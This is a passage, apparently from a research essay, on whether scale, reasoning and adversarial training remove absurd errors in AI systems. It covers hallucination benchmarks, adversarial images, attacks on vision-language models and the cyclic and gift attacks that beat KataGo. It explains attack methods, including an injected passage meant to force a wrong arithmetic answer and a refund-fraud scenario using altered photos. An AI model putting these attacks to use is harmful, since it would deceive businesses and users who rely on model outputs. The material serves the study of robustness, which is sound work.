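| HalluWorld, Claude Opus 4.6, working out consequences | 20.1% | 25.2% |

Reasoning usually reduced errors, but on TriviaQA it also caused some. It changed 12.3% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers from wrong to right and 5.4% from right to wrong. That 5.4% is more than a fifth of the answers that had been right without reasoning. Some of those answers would have changed on a second try anyway, and Qwen3-1.7B is a very small model.

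Extra reasoning does the clearest harm when models predict consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose from 19.7% to 24.0%, following the same pattern as Opus. The suggested explanation is that extra reasoning gives a model more room to invent plausible steps between what it has read and what it predicts. When the answer is in the text, the model uses the extra reasoning to read more carefully.

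More reasoning didn't steadily reduce hallucinations either. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting. Fan and colleagues point out that models write more detailed answers when they reason more, which creates more chances for error.

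On a separate set of 350 short questions, reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more and DeepSeek abstain less. Both models did better on questions about fictitious artworks and papers than on questions about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually seen some information about an obscure work, which prompts it to guess but isn't enough for a correct answer.

HalluHard also separates invented references from real references that don't support the claim. On research questions without web search, GPT-5.2 with reasoning failed on the reference for 28.1% of its claims and on the content for 73.8%. With web search, these rates fell to 6.4% and 51.6%. For Opus 4.5, reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. Search therefore removed most of the reference failures, which are the closest to absurd errors, but left many content failures.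 The exact rates are uncertain because the judge model agreed with human annotators on content only 88% of the time.

These questions are deliberately hard, and errors are rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports at least one major factual error in 4.8% of responses from gpt-5-thinking, 11.6% from gpt-5-main, 22.0% from o3 and 20.6% from GPT-4o. The two reasoning models, gpt-5-thinking and o3, differ from each other much more than o3 differs from GPT-4o.

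### Questions with false premises

Reasoning does worst on questions that a model should reject. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 names, such as "hemophilia lymphoma" and "Delta Air train crash", by recombining parts of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models either whether the thing existed or a question that assumed it did, such as where it happened.

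The wording of the question made a large difference. At its low reasoning setting, the open model GPT-OSS-20B accepted 4% of the made-up terms when asked whether they existed, but gave an answer for 73% when asked where they came from. The model could evidently recognise most of the terms as doubtful, but it usually treated them as real when the wording implied they existed. People sometimes accept false premises too, as most did when answering Kelly and colleagues' treaty question, so not every failure on this test is absurd.

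The reasoning models that Jung and Gonen tested did worse than most of the others, but this compares different models, so reasoning may not be the cause. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to medium cut its hallucination rate from 73% to 44%. The 44% is probably somewhat too low, because the model often ran out of space before finishing and Jung and Gonen excluded those attempts.

Larger models did not reliably hallucinate less. When asked what a made-up term meant, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave a meaning 26% of the time, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion did so 51% of the time. The Qwen3 models improved up to 14 billion parameters but got worse at 32 billion. Some of the small models' advantage comes from the fact that they generally declined to answer more often, even when the terms were real.

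*AbstentionBench* covers a wider range, with 20 question sets that include false premises, missing details and unknown answers. Across 20 models, greater scale did little to improve abstention. Jung and Gonen also cite its finding that reasoning training made models worse at abstaining.

BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev, has 100 questions that combine real technical terms into nonsense. Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, reports that models in several families clearly objected to these questions less often with reasoning switched on. The suggested reason is that reasoning training rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra time to build an answer. Arena's chart of this effect includes only the models that got worse, so it can't show the average effect.

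The scoring may also exaggerate the problem. *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the test, argues that the test heavily rewards refusing to engage. A model that notices the nonsense and then tries to guess what the user meant scores lower than one that stops after noticing it. Longer reasoning could make a model more likely to guess at the user's meaning without making it less likely to notice the nonsense.

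Training can make a large difference to whatever this scoring measures. Claude Opus 4.1 clearly objected to 43% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 79% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 91%. OpenAI's best result was 48%, for GPT-5.4. Google's results fell from 48% for Gemini 3 Pro to 37% for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sonnet 4.6 was one of the three judges, which might have helped Anthropic's models, but probably not by 40 points.

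Reasoning tends to reduce hallucination on factual questions but can increase it when the right response is to reject the question, so it doesn't raise hallucination in general. In tests that switch reasoning on and off, the hallucination rate usually changes by a few percentage points, while the rate for Google's reasoning models fell by more than 80 points in about a year. How developers train a model to respond when it doesn't know the answer seems to matter far more than whether it reasons first.

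## Adversarial images and the limits of scaling

The strongest claim about scale and reasoning training is that they leave no absurd errors for an opponent to find. Researchers have tested this longest in image recognition, where an opponent can alter a picture slightly and check whether the system still recognises it.

Scale has helped a great deal on pictures that nobody has altered to fool a model. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos et al., 2021) compared people with image classifiers on pictures with noise, low contrast and other distortions. Older classifiers had done much worse than people. The best of the newer ones, which had far more training data, matched or beat people on most of the sets. They still tended to fail on different pictures from people, though more data often narrowed this gap too. In 2023, Google researchers described a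 vision model with 22 billion parameters. When a picture combined the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant, most earlier models classified it by the skin. The new model went by shape in 87% of its decisions on such pictures, compared with 96% for people.

### How small changes mislead a classifier

An adversarial input is one that someone chooses or alters in order to make a system fail. An adversarial image is usually an ordinary picture with small changes to its pixels. Researchers limit the size of the changes so that the right answer should stay the same. If x is the original image and δ is the change, the altered image is x + δ, with the condition that

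- |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

Here ε is the limit, usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so no value may change by more than 8. A pixel with the values (120, 200, 64) could become (128, 192, 72), which is a slightly different green.

Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 in total. A simple classifier might rescale each value to lie between 0 and 1, multiply it by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and add up the results. If an attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers the others by the same amount, the total rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically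 move the total by only about 0.017. Real classifiers are more complicated, but an attacker who has a copy of one can still calculate which way to move each value.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every alteration an attacker could make within the limit. Researchers cannot try every alteration, so they run several strong attacks and count the images that the classifier still gets right. A published figure is therefore an upper bound that a better attack can lower.

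### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it and teach it the right answers for the altered images. If L is the loss (a measure of how wrong the model f is) and y is the correct label, the two kinds of training differ as follows:

- ordinary training minimises the average of L(f(x), y)
- adversarial training minimises the average of the largest L(f(x + δ), y) over all allowed δ

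To approximate the largest loss, the training program calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, moves each value by 2 in that direction, and repeats this ten times. A red value that starts at 120 can reach 128 after four steps in the same direction, where the program stops it. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on the original image and 3.0 on the altered one. Ordinary training would hardly change the model, because it already does well on the original, but adversarial training would correct it strongly. Each training step takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training.

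The table shows results for five classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The last column gives accuracy under the most successful attack known for each classifier.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Right on unaltered images | Right under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Adversarial training, 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
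| Adversarial training, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2024 model, from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), still seems to hold the record. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the record as 75.3%, which a modified version of the same model scored against the standard attacks. An attack tailored to the modification cut that to 73.1%. Another defence, from 2021, fell from 71.3% to 64.2% under an extra attack.

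Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared 41 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinary ones of the same design. The robust ones were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the average gap was 8.5 points. The record holder for robustness on CIFAR-10 comes within about a point of the undefended classifier in the table, but it was trained on hundreds of millions of extra images. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. Someone who faces no opponent would therefore get more errors from the most robust model than from the best ordinary one.

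### How much scale adds

Several groups have tried to work out whether more computing would close the remaining gap. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models on CIFAR-10 and fitted a formula to the best results at each level of computing:

- robust accuracy = 50.86 × (training compute)^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the computing multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, so a model at 70% would rise to only 71.6%. The formula can't hold forever, since it would eventually give accuracies above 100%, and the models used to fit it covered only a hundredfold range of computing.

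It was also somewhat too pessimistic, probably because these models learned from at most a million synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues used up to hundreds of millions. They found that earlier record holders had been too large for the amount of data they had. A model less than a third the size of an earlier record holder scored about one point higher with the same amount of computing. Scale has also helped more on ImageNet. *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, reports that a model trained on about five billion examples reached 71% robust accuracy there, over ten points more than earlier work, though the attacks were held to a tighter limit of 4/255.

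Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula that allows for a ceiling. With perfect synthetic data, it is:

- loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E stays the same. In one version of the fit, training with 10²⁵ operations, over a thousand times as many as the best model used, would reduce the loss to 0.53, of which 0.48 would remain at any scale. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%.

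Getting there would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take 25,000 of the leading chips of the time 3,000 years. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the small models it is based on, and a better training method could change it. But it suggests that scale alone is an unpromising way to solve even the problem of sorting tiny pictures into ten categories.

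### Altered images that fool people

Even the best possible model is predicted to get 10% of the altered images wrong, but those errors may not all be absurd, because people also misidentify some of these images. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 images, out of 10,000, that their best model got wrong under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled each one and rated their confidence as high or low. The people were right on about 64% of them. Their accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.5% if they were also right on every image that the model got right, which nobody tested.

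This is close to the predicted ceiling, probably because the attack had changed what some of the pictures showed. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, often because the picture now clearly showed the wrong thing. The others no longer showed a clear object. If people no longer see a horse in a picture of one, a model that calls it something else has not made an absurd error.

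An attacker can fool an undefended classifier with changes that mean nothing to people. Adversarial training removes many of those weaknesses, so the changes that still fool a robust model are more likely to be ones that people notice too.

Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%. The model therefore fails on about one valid image in five. People labelled an average of about 83% of those failures correctly. For the average to be that high, all three people must have agreed on the correct label for at least 900 of the failures. Those images, about a tenth of the valid set, are good candidates for absurd errors. The comparison slightly favors people, because the attack targeted only the model and because three researchers who know the data well are not typical. Still, the model has a real weakness here that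 flaws in the test can't explain.

### Larger language models as classifiers

Language models can also classify text, and an attacker can add words that shouldn't affect the answer. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested this with models from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. Some tasks were very easy, such as deciding whether the first word of a text is longer than the second. The attacks added a short string of meaningless text, and the researchers counted how often this made a right answer wrong.

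Without special training, larger models were sometimes much harder to fool. When models judged whether a reviewer liked a film, one attack worked almost every time on the smallest model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. But when they had to recognise spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference. These models are small by current standards and have no reasoning training, so the results don't show how a model like GPT-6 would do.

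Adversarial training protected models far more reliably than increasing their size did. On several tasks, five rounds cut the success rate of attacks from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, although each round required more compute. They were also better at resisting attacks that differed slightly from those in training. But when the added text appeared in a very different place, the training did not reliably protect models of any size.

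Attackers can use more compute too. Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker would need to maintain a 2% success rate as the defender used more for adversarial training. At every model size, when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker could keep up by less than doubling its own. If the attacker's requirement grew with the square root of the defender's compute, for instance, the attacker would need only ten times as much compute to match a hundredfold increase by the defender. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and if this trend continued, large enough models might eventually reverse it, but the attacker was still ahead at every size they studied.

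### Test-time compute as a defence

Nicholas Carlini, a specialist in adversarial attacks, has said that researchers in the field "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". The remark appears in OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which reports more hopeful results from giving a model longer to reason.

Zaremba and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini arithmetic problems and told them to ignore an accompanying passage. An attacker filled the passage with text meant to produce a particular wrong answer, such as 42. A person adding two numbers would hardly ever fall for this. For a given amount of attacker effort, the success rate tended towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The models had no training against these attacks, so longer reasoning might also work against unforeseen ones.

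More reasoning did not always help. When the attacker wanted the model to answer with seven times the correct number, a little more reasoning at first made the attack more successful, because the model had to solve the problem before it could give that wrong answer. Some attacks caused the model to reason less or to reason unproductively. Longer reasoning also made little difference where the rules were unclear. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that small open models also benefit from longer reasoning, but that it makes a model easier to attack if the attacker can read the reasoning.

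The gains on images were small. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that can process images on pictures that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its full range. Accuracy rose with longer reasoning, but only within a range of 54% to 60% on the altered pictures and 88% to 93% on the originals. Longer reasoning thus helped about equally on both sets and left a gap of around 30 points between them.

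Longer reasoning also did little to reduce the ordinary visual mistakes that Kelly and colleagues studied, probably because a model that misreads a picture then reasons from its mistake. Altered pixels may cause the same problem. In *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), step-by-step reasoning about pictures made models more accurate but also more sensitive to altered images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning protects a model best, including against attacks on images, if the model has already had some adversarial training. Extra reasoning may therefore supplement adversarial training but be unable to replace it.

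### Altered images and models from 2026

Current models that accept pictures and text are still easy to fool in this way. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that models would describe a different scene. They had no access to the inner workings of the commercial models they tested, yet a single altered photograph led six of these models to describe a market that wasn't in it. The table gives the share of altered photographs for which each model's description matched the false scene, as judged by another language model.

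| Model | Limit of 8/255 | Limit of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 77% |
| Claude 4.6 | 40% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53% | 81% |
| Average of six models | 48% | 81% |

The altered pictures look broadly like the originals, so most of these failures probably count as absurd errors. The models' average accuracy in answering questions about the pictures also fell, from 60.7% on the originals to 16.1% on the altered versions.

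An older attack worked on GPT-5.4 only 29% of the time at the larger limit. A developer who tested the model with that attack alone would have thought it far safer than it was. Nie and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helps, and found no reliable benefit. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 fell for their attack 64% of the time, compared with 70% when it reasoned a lot. If they used about 100 pictures for this comparison, as the round percentages suggest, the increase could easily be chance, but strong protection from reasoning would have produced a large drop.

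*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports success rates of up to 97% for adversarial images against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Success rates still reached 93% when the researchers prepared the images without querying the target model.

Neither group tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the newest models may resist these attacks better. Developers may also have made them more robust without making them larger. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, 2026) found that models became substantially more robust if the part that processes images had gone through large-scale adversarial training on both images and text. This training mattered more than size alone, though it gave only partial protection. Becoming capable of expert work did not make GPT-5.4 and its contemporaries robust in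 this way.

### Whether such inputs arise by accident

Adversarial images almost never occur by accident, so a sceptic could argue that they don't matter in ordinary use. In the simple classifier with 3,072 colour values, random noise moved the total about 55 times less than a deliberate change of the same size. Camera noise will almost never push thousands of values in just the wrong directions. A success rate of 81% under attack therefore doesn't show how often a model will misread ordinary photographs.

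The reply is much weaker when the person who supplies the picture gains from an error. Suppose a shop uses a model to approve refunds from photographs of damaged goods, and a dishonest customer's altered pictures succeed 48% of the time, the average rate at the smaller limit. If the customer can submit three different pictures and the results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.52³, or about 86%. The customer can also share a successful picture, which may then work against every shop that uses the same model.

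Researchers set the 8/255 limit to make the problem measurable, but a real opponent doesn't have to keep to it. A dishonest customer can crop the picture, add a sticker or photograph something else. In Go, an opponent can beat a superhuman program just by playing unusual legal moves. Robust accuracy measured within a small limit therefore understates what an opponent can do, even though some of the test images are unfairly hard.

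Models also misread pictures that nobody has altered. ImageNet-A is a set of ordinary photographs that researchers selected because earlier classifiers got them wrong. In Zaremba and colleagues' tests, o1's accuracy on it stayed between 72% and 80%, even with long reasoning. A user could take a picture like these by accident. Models may misread them for different reasons than they misread altered images, so a model that resists deliberate attacks could still fail on them.

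## Superhuman Go programs that lose to simple tricks

The best programs for the board game Go have been far stronger than any human player for years, so they can test whether absurd errors disappear once a system gets good enough. Image classifiers are a weaker test because they are at best slightly more accurate than people. In 2022, researchers showed that an opponent weak enough to lose to amateurs could beat one of the strongest Go programs almost every time.

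### Go and KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, normally can't be captured, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

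Most groups of stones have ends, like a branching twig. Occasionally a group joins up with itself, forming a ring around some of the opponent's stones.

KataGo is a free Go program that many professionals use for practice. It combines a neural network with a search, as its creator, David Wu, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. For each position, the network estimates which moves are most plausible and how likely each player is to win. The search tries the plausible moves, uses the network to evaluate the positions that follow, and looks further along the lines that seem best. Each pass of the search is called a visit, so the number of visits per move measures how much KataGo looks ahead.

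KataGo learns by playing against itself. KataGo's search makes it stronger than the network alone, so the network can improve by learning to predict the moves the search selects. A better network then makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats. By late 2023, KataGo needed only 64 search visits per move to play at a superhuman level.

### The cyclic attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. It played against fixed copies of KataGo and could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position. At first it learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and trained a new attacker. This one discovered the cyclic attack, which works roughly as follows:

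1. The attacker gets KataGo to surround some of its stones, so that KataGo's own stones join up in a ring.
2. The attacker fills the ring's liberties.
3. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, but it doesn't do so in time.
4. The attacker fills the last liberty and takes the whole ring off the board, which decides the game.

KataGo wrongly treats the ring as safe. For most of a typical game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often changed that estimate only one move before losing the ring.

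KataGo is much stronger than the best people when it uses 4,096 visits per move, but at that setting it still lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the attacker. Training the attacker took 10% to 14% as much computing as training KataGo, depending on the estimate used for KataGo. The attacker is otherwise a terrible player, and even novices could beat it when Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server for a month.

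Most people can't play Go at all, so this error is absurd only by comparison with people who can. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) judge in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an amateur who took over at the critical moment would make the right move almost every time. The stones inside the ring have few liberties and no way to escape, so the amateur could capture them. Taking over at that moment is easier than having to notice the danger during a whole game, but the novices who beat the attacker did so without this help.

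People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert Go player, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically any human or machine.

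Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to novices should win almost none of these games. People have since used cyclic attacks to beat both programs, as well as Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

### Three attempted defences

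Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo could learn to resist such attacks. One defence came from the KataGo project. In December 2022, the project began using hand-built positions with rings in them as starting points for 0.08% of KataGo's practice games, and it later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This is a mild form of the adversarial training that developers use on image classifiers.

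The training stopped the original attack, but not new ones. A retrained attacker used a different kind of ring to win 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from this attack to the training, and by May 2024 the same attacker won only 3% of games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring and beat the May version 75% of the time.

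The second defence trained the 2022 version of KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time with 256 visits. But it rarely reached 100%, even though the attackers were very weak players, and the attacker that trained after the last round beat it again.

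The third defence was a different kind of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which most layers combine information only from neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, in which each layer can relate any part of the board to any other. With 32,768 visits it played at about the level of top professionals, but it also lost to cyclic attacks.

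The table shows the number of visits per move in brackets after each win rate. The last column compares the compute used to train the attacker, including any earlier attackers it was built from, with the compute used to train the program it attacked.

| Program | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Win rate against more search | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attack | 97% (4,096) | 72% (10 million) | 10% |
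| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 65% (4,096) | 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% (512) | – | 6% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Newer cyclic attack | 75% (4,096) | 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final attacker from the rounds | 59% (4,096) | 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 81% (512) | 4% (4,096) | 5% |
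| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 78% (65,536) | – | 467% |

The percentages in the last column partly understate the attackers' advantage. By May 2024, KataGo's training had taken the equivalent of 41,511 days on one V100, a graphics processor common in AI research. The newest attacker started from an earlier one and needed only 293 more days, or 0.7% as much. Most of the training behind the 467% figure for the vision transformer went into the original attack on KataGo. Adapting that attack took about 409 days, compared with 563 to train the vision transformer.

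Nine rounds of training did help KataGo against attackers that could practise only on the finished program. Tseng and colleagues trained one such attacker, which won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and more training barely improved it. The attacker that won 42% of games at 65,536 visits had developed alongside KataGo, practising against each of its intermediate versions. Someone attacking a real product would usually have only the finished version to practise on.

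All the attackers from the nine rounds used rings, which varied in size, position and the stones inside them. A person would find these differences minor and every version about equally easy to stop. KataGo evidently learned to recognise particular rings without learning that rings in general can be captured.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. It exploits a rule called superko, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. Without such a rule, two players could capture and recapture the same stones forever.

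In the gift attack, KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones for no good reason, a mistake a person could avoid. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the move is illegal because it would repeat an earlier position. As a result, one of the attacker's groups survives when it had seemed certain to die, and KataGo loses the game.

KataGo had trained with the superko rule and receives a list of the points where the rule currently forbids a move. Giving away the stones wouldn't have helped KataGo even if the recapture had been legal. Superko very rarely affects which move is best, so KataGo's training included few cases where it does.

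After Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, the same attacker lost all 200 of its test games. Again, the repair worked once somebody had found the weakness. Finding weaknesses takes most of the computing for a defender too. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

### How much search helps

More search, KataGo's equivalent of test-time compute, helps only partly. Going from 4,096 to 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as much search, lowered the original attacker's win rate from 97% to 72%. The 72% figure comes from 50 games, so it could be off by about 12 points either way. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

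Tseng and colleagues compared how quickly extra search helps KataGo beat the attackers with how quickly it helps KataGo beat a copy of itself that searches a fixed amount. KataGo needed more search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat the copy, even though the copy is a far better player.

This is probably because the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network misjudges the ring as safe, it is likely to make the same mistake in many of the positions ten moves ahead. The search reveals the error only when it reaches the capture. Longer reasoning probably fails to correct misread pictures for a similar reason. More search protects KataGo much better against the gift attack, where the damage appears within a few moves.

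### Why the programs misjudge rings

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only against itself always faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If it treats a vulnerable ring as safe, neither side will attack the ring, and the program never gets the losses that would correct the error. More self-play would then make the program better at the kinds of games it already plays, but wouldn't expose the error.

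Writing as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu suggested more specifically that the network learns a procedure roughly like walking along a group in every direction and adding up the liberties and eyes until the group ends. This works for nearly all groups, but a ring has no end, so the procedure keeps going around and counts the same liberties repeatedly. For example, suppose a ring has five liberties and the stones attacking it have eight. The ring would lose a simple race to capture, but if the network counts its liberties three times, it gets 15, which makes defending seem unnecessary.

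One version of this idea blamed convolutional networks, because their layers mostly look at small areas. The vision transformer's defeat counts against that, and KataGo's network already had parts that combine information from the whole board. But a transformer could learn the same faulty shortcut, so the result doesn't rule out miscounting itself. Tseng and colleagues also mention that a network combining the two designs was harder to beat but still vulnerable.

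The miscounting and self-play explanations are compatible, since self-play would explain why the network rarely sees a ring in danger, and miscounting would explain how it responds when it does. Rings also break some of people's rules of thumb. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, a ring has two eyes that look false but keep it alive. Wu points out that this confuses people too at first, although they usually understand it after a short explanation.

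Nobody has tested the self-play explanation directly by training a strong Go program against a varied population of opponents and then attacking it. The nine rounds of training were a weak test because every new opponent used some form of the same trick. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might solve the problem, and they suggest looking for more efficient ways to generate them. Wu is less hopeful because rings can differ in size, liberties, eyes and surrounding groups, and these differences combine into far too many cases to cover one by one. They disagree about whether a network would eventually learn the general idea. So far, KataGo has needed new examples for each new variation.

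### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has improved since the win rates above were measured. In the interview with Go Magic, published in March 2026, Wu said that it now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there can always be some unusual combination of a large ring and its surroundings that the network misjudges.

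KataGo has also become stronger in general. According to its training log, the project began using a very strong large network in April 2026 and released one based on transformers that summer. AI Sensei, a company that sells analysis of Go games, reports that the transformer makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. That is encouraging, but fights in ordinary games are a much easier test than an opponent trained to find weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues' transformer failed against such an opponent, but it had only a small fraction of KataGo's training, so its failure doesn't settle whether KataGo's transformer would fail too.

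KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describes an experimental feature that can repair a blind spot without new training. When a user explores a line of play and KataGo finds a good move it had missed, it can store the correction and apply it to earlier positions in the game. This works only after the user has led KataGo to the blind spot.

In 2026, KataGo also lost a match to Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest player, by two games to one. Shin won by ordinary good play, without a trick, but he started with a two-stone handicap, which the Go teacher Nate Morse, in an interview with Lantz, values at about 18 points. Shin also had extra time, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), whose reviewer thinks people can no longer compete with the top programs on equal terms. Shin needed a two-stone start to beat KataGo by ordinary play, whereas Pelrine,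 using the cyclic attack, could give an older version nine stones and still win.

### From Go to other AI systems

In some ways, absurd errors should be easy to eliminate in Go. KataGo is much further above human level than an image classifier is. Its opponent can only place a stone or pass, while someone attacking a language model can type almost anything. KataGo also spends its whole training playing against an opponent that is trying to win. If good average-case performance guaranteed good worst-case performance, we would expect to see both in KataGo.

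After the nine rounds, the defended program played worse than the undefended 2022 version it had started from, losing 66% of their games. Tseng and colleagues had accepted in advance that it might become weaker. A longer training run might have avoided this, and Go shouldn't force a choice between playing well and resisting attacks, because a perfect player would do both. Still, the decline resembles the loss of ordinary accuracy that adversarial training usually causes in image classifiers.

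In other respects, the Go results are weaker evidence about language models. KataGo only plays Go and can't reason in words. A beginner can understand a warning to watch out for rings, but KataGo has no way to use it. A language model can follow a warning, and its training data may even describe its typical failures. But a warning helps only if somebody already knows the weakness, and it can lead to the opposite mistake. When Li and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-R1 to consider missing requirements, it began to report them where there were none.

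KataGo's worst failures also came against opponents trained specifically to beat it. The original attacker's training would have taken about six years on a single V100, and it needed unlimited access to a copy of KataGo that never changed. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can block suspicious users and update the model. Ordinary players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Wu had noticed years earlier, however, that such programs misjudged rings.

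This is less reassuring than it seems, because a trick takes much less effort to use once someone has discovered it. Pelrine needed only the records of earlier games. An attacker could develop a trick on a freely available model and then use it on a commercial one, as researchers have done with altered images.

KataGo can also fail badly without an opponent causing it to. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, its standard networks play nonsensically on boards with more than 30 lines per side, whereas a person who can play on a normal board can play sensibly on a larger one. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is used. A volunteer spent months on extra training and produced a network that plays well on these boards, so training on the right examples corrected this failure, as it did the others.

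The Go results provide the least evidence about scale. KataGo's training compute roughly doubled between the 2022 version and the May 2024 version, and cyclic attacks still worked. But a doubling is small compared with the growth of language models, and nobody has repeated these attacks on a Go program with a hundred times as much training. If the explanation Tseng and colleagues favour is right, self-play might not supply the missing examples at any scale. Language models learn from a much wider range of material, so more training is more likely to include the cases they now get wrong.

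## What a human check adds when errors are rare

In a human check, a person reviews an AI output before it takes effect and can reject it. The reviewer needn't be better than the system overall, as long as they can spot the occasional output that is badly wrong. The same idea is behind having an amateur take over from KataGo at the critical moment. But unlike the amateur, who steps in exactly when needed, a reviewer may have to read thousands of correct outputs to reach one wrong one.

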